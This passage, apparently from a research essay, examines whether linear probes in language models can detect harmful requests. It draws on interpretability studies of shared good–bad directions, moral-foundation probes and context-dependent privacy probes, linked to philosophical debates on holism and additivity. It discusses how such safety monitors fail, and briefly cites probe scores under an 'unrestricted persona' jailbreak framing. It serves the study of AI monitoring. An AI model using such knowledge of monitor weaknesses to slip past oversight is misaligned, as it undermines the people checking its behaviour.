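where g is common to all kinds and r_k is specific to one. If g and the specific parts are equally long and all perpendicular, the vectors for fraud and hate speech have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose also that the best probe for hate speech separates harmful from harmless requests by three standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.98 if the scores follow bell curves. A probe trained only on fraud would then have an AUC of 0.86 on hate speech. One trained on many other kinds of harm would come close to g and reach about 0.93. General probes would work on new kinds of harm, but specialised ones would work better.

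Shapelessness is the claim that harmful things share no pattern that can be stated in neutral terms. Whether a common part g would refute it depends on what g responds to. If g responds to illegality or physical danger, it follows a fairly neutral pattern but misses harms that are legal and physically safe, such as cruelly humiliating someone. If g responds to the fact that people condemn both fraud and hate speech, then what the two share is evaluative, as a defender of shapelessness would expect.

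Researchers could test this by having annotators record only neutral facts about each request, such as whether it involves injury, lost money or a broken law. They could then check whether these facts predict the scores along g for a kind of harm left out of training. If the facts predicted the scores and g sorted the new cases correctly, researchers would have good reason to doubt that harm is shapeless. A failure would be less informative, because the annotators might have recorded the wrong facts.

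Harmfulness might not be shapeless even if the different kinds of harm had no common part. Each kind might have its own neutral description, and "harmful" would then cover a list of them, much as "jade" covers two minerals. But a model that represented harm only as a list would have trouble with kinds of harm absent from its training data, whereas people readily extend the word to new ones.

The specific parts may also matter to the philosophical dispute. Burton analysed "selfish" as "bad in a certain way", where the details of each case determine the way. If the specific parts for some kinds of harm carry harmfulness of their own, rather than only feeding the general signal in later layers, a model may represent fraud and hate speech as bad in different ways. A single score would then measure only how bad they are in the way they share.

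## Whether models represent good and bad separately from content

If fraud and hate speech share a direction because both are bad, that direction should also matter for judgments unrelated to harm, such as that a mural is ugly or a shortcut is unwise. The model would then represent how good something is separately from what it is, as in two-component views of thick concepts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this in 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

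The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, with one version better than the other. Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing their intended categories. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four annotators agreed both about which version was better and about whether a moral standard, some other standard or none applied.

| Kind of judgment | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
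|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (the person's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
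| Descriptive (nobody's conduct) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

Some of the words that differ, such as "mocking" and "hacking", are thick.

In the main tests, each phrase came after two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad. The prompt ended in either "is morally" or "is". A phrase's score, S, is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The difference between a pair's two scores measures how much more the model's predictions favor positive words over negative ones after the better version than after the worse one.

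### Copying one component's output

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model carry such a preference. They record a component's output on one prompt, run the model on a slightly different prompt, and substitute the recorded output for the new one. If the model's answer changes, the difference between the component's two outputs affects the answer.

Liga and colleagues patched one attention head at a time. The smallest Llama model in the study has 512 of these components, which move information between tokens. The calculation is

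effect of a head = S(worse version, with the head's output copied from the better version) − S(worse version)

share of a head = |its effect| / sum of |effect| over all heads

Suppose the phrase about mocking a child scores −0.3. If replacing one head's output with its output on the phrase about comforting the child raises the score to −0.1, the head's effect is 0.2. If the absolute effects of all the heads add up to 4, this head's share is 5%.

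Without shares, most of a model's heads can appear specific to morality. In an earlier search, 442 of the smallest Llama's 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. But the descriptive pairs also differed from the moral pairs in their endings and answer words. The average effects on moral pairs and on other normative pairs with the same ending were almost equal.

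They used the same search to choose the ten heads in each model whose effects differed most between moral and descriptive pairs. If models had separate machinery for morality, these heads would be good candidates for it and should account for a larger share of the effect on new moral pairs than on new pairs about manners or prudence.

### The same heads for manners and morals

Pooled over the 14 models, the ten heads carried the same share on moral pairs as on pairs about the four other standards (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompt ended in "is" instead of "is morally", the ratio was 0.90, so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs.

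The models also depend on these heads. With prompts ending in "morally", replacing the heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs, while doing the same to random sets of ten heads removed about 1%. Liga and colleagues repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments by other researchers. It removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable scenarios and unacceptable ones, such as smothering a crying baby, compared with 1% to 3% for random sets. Most of the preference remained each time, so the ten heads produce only part of it.

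The heads aren't specific to judging conduct either. Their share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive pairs, but the descriptive phrases were all about things, such as harvests. The researchers therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on normative pairs. With it, their share was about halfway between their share on normative pairs and their share on pairs about things.

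The same attention heads contribute to the model's judgments of both setbacks and wrongs. This matters for harm because, as Feinberg argued, the two are distinct. Losing a raffle, for example, leaves people worse off without wronging them.

### A shared direction or a shared answer

Liga and colleagues also used steering to test a direction rather than individual heads. They took last-token activations three quarters of the way through each model, subtracted the mean for the worse versions from the mean for the better ones, and added the resulting direction to the activations for other pairs. This raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models, by 40% to 240% of the gap between a pair's two versions.

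They also computed the direction separately from moral pairs and from the other normative pairs. The cosine between the two was 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. To see how much room this leaves for a specifically moral kind of badness, suppose that each direction is a common vector g plus a remainder, that both remainders have length ‖r‖, and that all three vectors are perpendicular. Then

cosine = ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + ‖r‖²)

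The remainder is 6% of a direction's squared length if the cosine is 0.94 and 28% if it is 0.72. Some of the remainder will be noise, because each average covers a limited number of pairs.

The additive model predicts a shared direction of this kind, but the scoring method could also explain it. The researchers scored every prompt by the same 28 answer words, so late in the model, at the last token, the direction may represent little more than which of those words is about to appear. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction may simply promote the word "No". In the smallest Llama, reversing a direction built from the answer words was enough to reverse the preference on every kind of pair.

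Another test listed the two versions as options A and B and asked the model to choose, so the answer contained no evaluative words. Ablating the ten heads removed a median of 24% of the preference on moral pairs, compared with 5% for random heads, but the effect was larger than for every random set in only six of the 14 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the ten heads removed 44% of the preference when the model chose between the options, and 15% when it only had to say which option contained a particular word. In some models, then, the shared heads seem to do more than select a positive or negative word.

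### Which standard applies

Models can use the same heads for different kinds of judgment and still distinguish between them. Liga and colleagues gave each model a phrase followed by "is a matter of" and had it complete the sentence, with five example sentences to supply the vocabulary. Among words for the five standards, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of prompts, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

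The information is present even when the model isn't asked for it. A Jacobian lens estimates from an intermediate activation which words the model is about to produce. In the eight models with up to three billion parameters, on prompts ending in "is", the lens gave moral words a higher probability after moral phrases than after other normative phrases, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 at the best layer.

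The lens also provides a direction for the moral words. In seven of the eight models, removing this direction or exchanging it for that of another standard reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and reduced the preference on other pairs by less or not at all. Because the direction came from the model's vocabulary and not from the test pairs, the effect can't come from choosing a direction that happened to suit those pairs. When the prompt ended in "morally", the effect was specific to moral pairs in only one model, perhaps because the word had already supplied the standard.

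The standard and the verdict are not fully independent. Liga and colleagues computed another direction, from the other normative phrases towards the moral ones. Adding it made every model more likely to call a phrase a matter of morality. On prompts ending in "is", it also lowered the evaluation of every kind of phrase, by 5% to 51% of the gap. The new direction's cosine with the good–bad direction ranged from −0.01 to −0.47. In most of these models, treating something as a moral matter seems to go with treating it as somewhat bad.

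Features that seem to represent moral content can instead be responding to a surface cue. The sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral in the earlier search mostly responded to the word "morally" at the end of a prompt. They were 70% to 99% as active on nonsense, such as calling a harvest "morally" good or bad, as on real moral phrases. Without the word, they barely activated even on moral phrases.

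### Pairs that differ in a neutral word

"Comforting" is positive and "mocking" is negative in almost any sentence. A model could therefore rank the better version higher in many pairs of sentences using only the positive or negative associations of single words. This would produce a shared good–bad direction even if the model never evaluated the act as a whole.

The pairs most relevant to thick concepts don't have this problem. Liga and colleagues wrote 80 pairs whose versions differ only in a word with no valence of its own, such as "with" or "without", "before" or "after", or a number. One such pair might contrast reading a friend's diary with permission and reading it without permission. "Without" makes this act worse, but it can make another act better, as in leaving a party without insulting the host. The evaluation depends on how the word combines with the rest of the phrase, as we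 would expect from holism about reasons.

Three language models that had agreed closely with the human annotators on the original pairs checked these pairs, and 73 passed. The researchers used the 73 pairs to follow up an earlier result about neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. In four Llama models, ablating the 25 neurons per layer that best distinguished moral from other normative pairs had reduced the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 9% and barely affected the other pairs.

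Among pairs that differ in a neutral word, ablating these neurons reduced the preference on moral pairs by 6% in one Llama model and 3% in another, and slightly raised the preference on other normative pairs. If the neurons responded only to loaded words, ablating them should have no specifically moral effect on these pairs. A small part of moral judgment in these two models therefore depends on more than the valence of the changed word.

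Another set of pairs suggests that the neurons respond to the situation rather than to the moral standard. Each moral pair has a prudential twin that differs only in who bears the consequences. For example, one moral pair is about fastening your child's seatbelt before driving off, and its twin is about fastening your own. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the neurons reduced the preference by 5.9% on the moral pairs and 5.4% on their prudential twins.

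The models' answers did distinguish the twins. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference was stronger when the consequences fell on other people, and it was never weaker. So a model can give more weight to harming others even if most of the components researchers have identified treat the two cases alike.

The neutral-word experiment tested the neurons, but not the ten heads or the shared good–bad direction. If adding or removing that direction changed judgments of the diary as much as judgments of mockery, this would be better evidence that it represents the evaluation of whole acts. If judgments of the diary barely changed, the direction might mainly reflect loaded words.

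### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish kinds of goodness that people easily tell apart. They took 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and wrote each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. One group of people rated the 68 sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .05.

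In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was .46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while people gave it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence with an error, about using one's "retirement saving" to provide clean water, while people gave it 4.95.

Cho and colleagues also added irrelevant objects to the same actions, such as a cheap or expensive clock near someone selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and asked the models to rate economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated at .73 with morality but only .30 with the logarithm of the object's real price.

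Other models showed less of this, or showed it for only one kind of rating:

| Model | Correlation of grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Correlation of price ratings with moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .45 | .73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .40 | .14 |
| Qwen3 32B | .04 | .34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | .09 | .46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | .08 | .28 |
| GPT-4o mini | .12 | .00 |
| GPT-3.5 | .56 | .46 |

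Cho and colleagues say that closed-weight models did not show the leak into grammar. This matches the table's results for the newer closed-weight models but not for GPT-3.5. Parameter count did not predict the leak in either kind of rating.

Moral value affected grammar ratings, but grammatical errors did not make acts seem less moral. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of .97 with people's moral ratings and only about .05 with people's grammar ratings. A single vector for every kind of goodness would predict effects in both directions. Instead, moral content seems to interfere with the model's grammar judgments even though the model distinguishes the two. This is reassuring for a harm detector, since it suggests that clumsy English need not make a request look immoral.

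The researchers then intervened on a moral direction, which they computed from 48 good actions and 48 bad ones. Ordinary ablation of this direction had no reliable effect, so they used "double" ablation, which replaces x with

x − 2(v·x)v

The intervention reverses the activation's projection onto v instead of removing it, so a score of 3 becomes −3. In Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from .20 to as much as .55. Intervening in the middle layers also moved the model's grammar ratings closer to people's ratings.

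Oddly, reversing the moral signal helped more than removing it, possibly because the direction carries only part of that signal. Suppose a grammar rating is G + M, where G is the correct rating and M is an unrelated moral leak. If the direction carries all of M, removing it leaves G, and reversing it gives G − M, which is no closer to G than the original rating. If the direction carries only half of M, removing it leaves G + M/2, and reversing it leaves G.

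That would fit Cho and colleagues' suggestion that models may represent morality redundantly. It would also help explain why Qwen's moral ratings still correlated at .68 with people's ratings after the intervention, down from .92. The experiment is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings, but it suggests that one direction doesn't hold all of that information.

Both studies include Qwen2.5 7B. When Liga and colleagues asked its instruction-tuned version which standard applied, its answers matched the annotators' on 87% of prompts. A model can thus identify which kind of goodness a question is about and still give an answer that is affected by another kind.

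### Harm and other moral concerns

Harm is only one of the concerns people call moral. Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account in psychology, lists care/harm alongside fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and sometimes liberty. A rival theory holds that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. If models represented morality that way, the directions for the other concerns would be nearly the same as the direction for harm.

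The directions for different moral concerns differ substantially in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six linear probes, one for each concern. Each probe distinguished 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched for topic and structure. At layer 7, the cosine similarities between the care/harm direction and the other five were between 0.19 and 0.26, and the average over all pairs of concerns was 0.26.

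The directions do share something, though. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality, in the same way, and their average cosine similarity was just 0.013. But when probes for six non-moral concepts shared one set of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. This supports the suspicion that Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes looked alike partly because they used Alpaca as the harmless class.

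The moral directions may share something other than badness. The probes distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, rather than good acts from bad ones, and moral sentences tend to be more emotional. Reblitz-Richardson identifies emotional charge as the main explanation that the study leaves untested.

Directions for conflicts between two concerns look even less like simple sums of the concerns' own directions. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. On average, at most about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two concerns, compared with 4% for unrelated concerns. However, each probe had only about 16 training pairs, so noise alone could push much of its direction out of that plane.

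Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each of five moral concerns by comparing scenarios about it with scenarios about ordinary social norms, then used the directions to score human-labelled Reddit posts. The separation was modest, with an average AUC of 0.66 over the five concerns in the base model where it was strongest, even with the best layer chosen for each concern.

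In most of the models, fairness, loyalty and authority formed a cluster, while care and sanctity were each separate. Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care, and sanctity with loyalty and authority. Reblitz-Richardson also found no sign of the theory's grouping, but in OLMo care and sanctity usually fell into the same cluster. Both studies found that care/harm has its own direction, but their results differ on which other concerns are close to it.

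In the data used by Yu and colleagues, scenarios about loyalty were on average more positive in tone than the social-norm scenarios, and those about authority were more negative, so unpleasantness alone probably doesn't explain the directions. The researchers see their results as support for theories that morality involves several concerns, but they caution that the geometry may reflect how developers train models and isn't a direct test of human morality.

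These results suggest that a harm probe whose direction was learned mostly from examples of injury and cruelty could miss requests that people condemn as betrayals.

### Separate parts in a model and in a concept

The shared good–bad direction fits the additive model better than the interaction model, since directions from moral and from other normative pairs are so similar. Defenders of separability can reasonably cite it as an example of how evaluation might exist apart from the things evaluated. But the separation is incomplete, because moral value affects some models' ratings of grammar and price, and a small part of moral judgment depends on information that other judgments don't use.

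Someone who thinks that evaluation and description are inseparable could also accept the shared direction. Roberts holds that judging an act overall is a further step after recognising it as tactful. The researchers measured the shared direction late in the model, at the token where the model was about to give such an overall judgement. Recognising that someone was mocking a child may already have required evaluation in earlier layers.

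Separability also requires that mockery can be described without evaluating it. Researchers could test this by ablating the good–bad direction at every layer and then training a probe to distinguish mockery from friendly teasing. If the probe failed on new cases, valence might be part of how the model identifies mockery. If it succeeded, the rest of the activation would be enough to identify mockery without an overall judgment of good or bad. But the activation might still contain what Väyrynen calls embedded evaluations, such as a judgment about how much respect a child deserves.

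Even a clear result would be evidence about how the model works, not about the human concept. A model has to produce words like "good" and "bad" after many different descriptions, so reusing the same components is efficient however the concepts are structured. Similarly, a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, but that doesn't mean the concept of multiplication contains the concept of length.

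A developer may care more about how much of a harmfulness direction is general valence. If most of it is, a probe could give high scores to harmless requests about unpleasant things, such as a farmer's question about a failed harvest or a student's essay on an ugly building. Neither Liga and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues tested requests to a chatbot. Researchers could check by projecting chatbot requests onto both the harmfulness direction and the good–bad direction. They could then remove the part of the harmfulness direction that it shares with valence and test whether the rest still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

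## Cases where context decides whether something is harmful

A doctor who asks a patient's AI assistant for the patient's medical history is usually entitled to it, but a mortgage lender usually isn't. To tell these requests apart, a probe has to respond to who is asking as well as what they ask for. If it subtracted a fixed amount from the harmfulness score whenever a doctor asked, it would also lower the score when a doctor asks for the patient's bank statements, which a lender may need and a doctor doesn't. Philosophers have found a similar problem with adding up moral reasons.

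### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is the view that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. His first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that swaps how red and blue look to you, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. It then gives you no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one that is outweighed.

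Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the act protests a law that interferes in private life. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but the fact that the torturer is sweating gives nobody a reason to do it. In another of Dancy's cases, retold in Levine's *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, something a person borrowed turns out to be stolen, so they no longer have the usual reason to return it to the lender.

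Holists distinguish a reason from the circumstances that affect it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny is a reason to make it. An audience that will enjoy the joke enables this reason, and a mood that is too sombre strengthens it. If the remark is offensive, that may defeat the reason, leaving it with no force, whereas a reason that is only outweighed still has some.

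### The additive fallacy

In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argued against the common practice of testing whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels compared two such cases in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

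As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan thought Rachels's inference assumes that a factor that matters anywhere must make a difference in every such pair. That would follow if an act's moral status were the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its features, but Kagan asked why the effects should add up instead of, say, multiplying. Someone could also describe an equally well-matched pair in which the killing seems far worse. If Rachels's inference were valid, the two pairs together would prove that killing both is and isn't worse than letting die.

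A ceiling is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that

badness = the smaller of 10 and (motive + killing)

where a murderous motive contributes 10 and killing contributes 4. Smith and Jones both score 10, because the motive alone reaches the ceiling. For two people without a bad motive, the one who kills scores 4 and the one who lets someone die scores 0. Killing matters in this formula, but Rachels's pair can't reveal it.

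Scott Hill offers a reply to Rachels different from Kagan's, arguing that the cases aren't properly matched because Jones could have chosen between killing and letting die, while Smith had no chance to merely let his cousin die.

In a linear probe, changing one coordinate of an activation by a given amount changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other coordinates are. This is the assumption Kagan criticised, applied to activation coordinates. Whether it is a mistake here depends on what the coordinates represent.

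### Describing the case more fully

Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, can reply that a feature counts for an act in one case and against it in another only when we describe the feature incompletely. For example, a promise is not always a reason to act, because someone may have promised to do something immoral. The generalist can say that the reason is having promised to do something that isn't immoral. To exclude promises made under threat, the generalist can add that the promise must have been made without threats. A feature described in enough detail might then have the same weight in every case.

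Dancy answers that the long description isn't itself a reason. The promise counts in favour of the act, and the absence of threats only enables it to do so. The full description guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in the case. Other critics worry that such detailed reasons would rarely recur.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives a formal argument on the generalist's side, using a view inspired by Kant. It is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. Happiness therefore has no constant value of its own. Suppose the four possible situations have these values:

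| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 3 | 1 |
| Vicious | −3 | −1 |

Brown shows that we can still obtain such values by addition if we choose different parts. Take four facts of the form "this person isn't both virtuous and happy", one for each cell, and give each the opposite of its cell's value:

- not both virtuous and happy: −3
- not both virtuous and unhappy: −1
- not both vicious and happy: 3
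- not both vicious and unhappy: 1

The last three facts are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values sum to −1 + 3 + 1 = 3, which matches the table. The sums for the other cells match too. Brown concludes that additivity hardly limits what anyone can say about the value of whole situations of this kind. The familiar counterexamples arise because the parts overlap, so adding their values counts something twice.

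A developer can't choose the parts freely, as Brown can, because a probe has to use the activation at some layer, and the model has already determined what that activation contains. As in the earlier example of the doctor and the drug, a linear probe can reproduce the Kantian ranking only if the layer records the combination of virtue and happiness, not just each one separately. The probe works the same way whether we call the absence of threats part of a reason or a condition that enables one.

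### Why holism isn't shapelessness

Holism concerns how features combine, while shapelessness concerns whether the things a concept covers share a neutral pattern. Reasons can be holistic even when there is such a pattern, because a simple neutral rule can determine whether a feature counts for or against a conclusion. In Dancy's example, a drug makes blue things look red, and the rule is easy to learn: a red appearance indicates a blue thing if you have taken the drug and a red thing if you haven't.

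Conversely, cruelty might always count against an act even if no one can explain what all cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Margaret Little doubts that anyone can, or that anyone can explain without that concept why a painful spinal tap isn't cruel (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Roger Crisp similarly thinks that virtues such as generosity and honesty always count in an act's favour. Dancy disagrees, and thinks that a cruel response is sometimes exactly the right one.

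If harm is shapeless, a probe may fail on unfamiliar kinds of harm because they share no neutral pattern with the familiar ones. It may also fail on a familiar request in an unfamiliar setting if reasons are holistic, even when the rule that connects them is short.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that a disclosure respects privacy if it fits the norms of its context. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) summarises the relevant factors as the roles of the sender and recipient, the person the information is about, the channel, and the principle that governs the transmission. For example, it may be proper for a doctor to learn a patient's old diagnosis but improper for an insurer to learn it. A list of private words could not capture this difference, because the words are the same in both cases.

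Das and Fioretto turn the account into a function ψ(a, ρ), which equals 1 if it is appropriate to disclose attribute a to someone in role ρ and 0 if it isn't. For the doctor and the lender, the values might be:

| Information | To the doctor | To the mortgage lender |
|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 1 | 0 |
| Bank statements | 0 | 1 |

No linear rule that uses only the information and the recipient can sort these four cases, for the same reason that none could identify harm in the example of the doctor and the drug. A generalist can accept this, because the table states the rule completely and neutrally. But filling in the table requires judging what each recipient ought to know, and Das and Fioretto's function records that judgement but not how to reach it.

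### Probes for two privacy settings

Das and Fioretto trained logistic probes to detect requests for information that an assistant shouldn't disclose. In their insurance setting, the assistant has a patient's records and is talking to an insurance agent. It may disclose only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, current conditions, latest hospital visit, and whatever else the agent needs for billing. In the scheduling setting, the assistant is arranging a meeting with an interviewer and may reveal free time slots but not busy ones.

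The first probe tested on the insurance requests was a general harm probe, trained on GPT-OSS 20B's activations for 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. Its accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer and was close to chance at several, especially the later ones. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the scores for forbidden and permitted requests were almost indistinguishable.

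Llama Guard 4, a separate safety model, also did badly on single requests, even though Das and Fioretto gave it the written privacy rule. It flagged every forbidden request but also 75.69% of the permitted ones, so having the relevant facts in the input is evidently not enough to tell the two apart.

Probes trained on the insurance setting itself reached or came close to 100% accuracy on test examples in all but the first few layers of three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on the scheduling setting also reached 100% in many layers. Yet in Qwen 2.5 32B, the directions for the two settings were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0 across layers. Das and Fioretto conclude that models have no universal, context-free concept of harmfulness, and that developers need a separate privacy probe for each context.

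The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The insurance data contain only 80 prompts, with ten for each of four forbidden attributes and 40 harmless ones. Combining each prompt with 200 patient profiles produced 16,000 examples. Das and Fioretto made sure that no combination of prompt and profile appeared in both the training and the test data, but they don't say that they kept the prompts separate. If they split the combinations at random, almost every test prompt also appeared in training with another patient's profile. A probe could then succeed by recognising the 80 prompts, which is easy for a linear rule with thousands of weights. Style is a less likely explanation for the probe's success, because they matched the style of the harmless prompts to that of the forbidden ones.

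Perpendicular directions don't prove that the settings have nothing in common either. Suppose in both settings the forbidden requests average (2, 2) and the permitted ones (0, 0). If the second coordinate is very noisy in the insurance data and the first is very noisy in the scheduling data, the insurance probe will rely on the first coordinate and the scheduling probe on the second. The probes will be nearly perpendicular, even though the average difference between forbidden and permitted requests is the same in both settings. A more direct test would be to use the insurance probe to rank scheduling requests.

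The general probe's failure is more informative, but it concerns one probe, one model and one setting. It is also unclear whether the probe should have flagged these requests. An insurance agent who asks about an old illness breaks the assistant's rule, but the request may not resemble anything labelled harmful in a general dataset. Many disclosure rules, like the copyright policies discussed earlier, forbid things that few people would call harmful without knowing the rule.

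### Who decides what is forbidden

Das and Fioretto also built a privacy probe from simpler probes. For each sensitive attribute, they trained a probe to distinguish prompts that ask for it from general prompts that don't mention it, then combined the probes for the forbidden attributes. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the combined probe was more than 93.5% accurate on insurance requests in most of the later layers, and reached 98.18% at layer 47.

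Roughly, the combined score is

s(x) = b + Σ (1 − ψ(a, ρ)) · q_a(x)

where q_a(x) is the score of the probe for attribute a, and the sum runs over all the attributes. The factor 1 − ψ(a, ρ) is 1 if the rule forbids disclosing a to this recipient and 0 if it allows it, so only the forbidden attributes contribute.

Each attribute probe measures something descriptive, such as whether a prompt asks for the patient's medical history. The evaluation comes from ψ, which a person wrote before anyone combined the probes. If a doctor replaces the insurance agent, the score for "asks for medical history" can stay the same, and the combined probe will give the right answer only if somebody changes ψ. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that their method relies on the norms defined in training and that the developer must define them fully.

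Given a list of forbidden attributes, McDowell's outsider could use this method to sort the requests without understanding why insurers shouldn't see old diagnoses. This works because the list defines "forbidden request" in neutral terms, so the outsider's success wouldn't show whether "cruel" or "harmful" can be defined that way.

The insurance assistant's instructions contain the privacy rule, so the rule may have been in the model's context before each prompt. If so, every request for a forbidden attribute was also a request for something the model had been told to withhold. The "attribute" probes might therefore detect whether the information is forbidden as well as the attribute itself.

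Researchers could change the written rule to test whether the probes detect the attribute or the model's application of the rule. They would edit the instructions to allow the disclosure of medical history, keep the request the same, and apply the old probes without retraining. If the score stayed high, the probes would be detecting the attribute, and the evaluation would come entirely from outside the model. If the score fell, the activations would reflect the model's application of the rule to the request, but the model would still only be applying a rule it was given. To find out whether it can judge for itself what is appropriate, researchers would have to remove the rule and leave only the facts about who is asking and why.

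### Holding the request fixed

Das and Fioretto varied what someone asks for and kept the recipient the same within each setting. Testing sensitivity to context requires keeping the request the same and varying the user, purpose or setting. Das and Fioretto also used PrivacyLens, a benchmark of short privacy scenarios with more varied contexts. But they combined the same 100 forbidden and 100 permitted prompts with all 493 scenarios, so a prompt's label apparently never depended on the scenario.

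The matched pairs in Schwarz's study don't test this either, because the two requests in a pair ask for different actions. Schwarz recognises that a person's role and authorisation can change what help is appropriate, but deliberately tests only the request as expressed, not the user's hidden intent or whether the authorisation is real. The falls in AUC therefore show how well probes distinguish between actions on the same topic, not what would happen if only the user changed.

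Some experiments by other groups come closer. Liga and colleagues used pairs in which only a neutral word changes, such as reading a diary with or without permission. The act stays the same while a circumstance varies, and at least two models seemed to take the combination into account. But the pairs were short descriptions of conduct, not requests to a chatbot, and the researchers didn't train a harm probe on them. Chua and colleagues found that harmful requests still scored high when the prompt gave the model an unrestricted persona. This is the right result, because the persona doesn't make the requests harmless, but a probe that ignored context altogether would produce it too.

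A full test needs contexts that change whether a request is harmful. For example, the request "Write an email that will get our staff to enter their passwords on this page" could appear in two versions. In one, a security firm's system prompt describes a training exercise that the client has approved. In the other, the user has mentioned being dismissed last week and still wanting access to the payroll. Across many such pairs, researchers could compare the probe's scores at the last token of the request, which is the same in both versions, and count how often the harmful version scores higher.

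Kagan's argument implies that if researchers put "I am a chemist" in front of a request for a nerve agent and the probe's score doesn't change, they can't infer that the probe ignores occupations. The request may be so dangerous that the user's occupation shouldn't matter. The same probe might respond strongly to occupation when the request is about storing solvents. Similarly, setting a burglary in a novel usually makes a vague description of it harmless, but working instructions for making a poison are just as useful to a poisoner when they appear in a novel.

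### What a probe needs in order to follow context

A probe can reflect context only if the relevant facts appear in the text at or before the token it reads, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. An approval in the system prompt can therefore affect the score of a probe that reads the end of the request, but an explanation in the next message comes too late.

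The model must also have combined those facts by the layer that the probe reads. A layer might record that the user is a doctor and that the request is for bank statements without recording the mismatch between them.

Even if the model has perfectly combined what is requested with who is asking, a probe can fail because of its training data. Let q be +1 if the request is for medical history and −1 if it is for bank statements. Let r be +1 if the lender is asking and −1 if the doctor is. The request is improper whenever qr = +1. Suppose a layer contains all three numbers, (q, r, qr), so the third coordinate alone gives the right answer.

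If every training example involves the lender, the improper requests have the activation (1, 1, 1) and the proper ones (−1, 1, −1). The difference of means is (2, 0, 2), which gives equal weight to the topic and to the combination. This probe separates the lender's requests perfectly. But the doctor's request for medical history, (1, −1, −1), scores 2 − 2 = 0, and the doctor's request for bank statements, (−1, −1, 1), scores −2 + 2 = 0. The probe gives the doctor's proper and improper requests the same score, even though the third coordinate of the model's activation differs between them.

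The result is worse if the model represents topics more strongly than combinations. With activations (3q, r, qr), the same training gives the direction (6, 0, 2). The doctor's proper request for medical history now scores 16 and the improper request for bank statements scores −16, so the direction ranks the proper request as more harmful.

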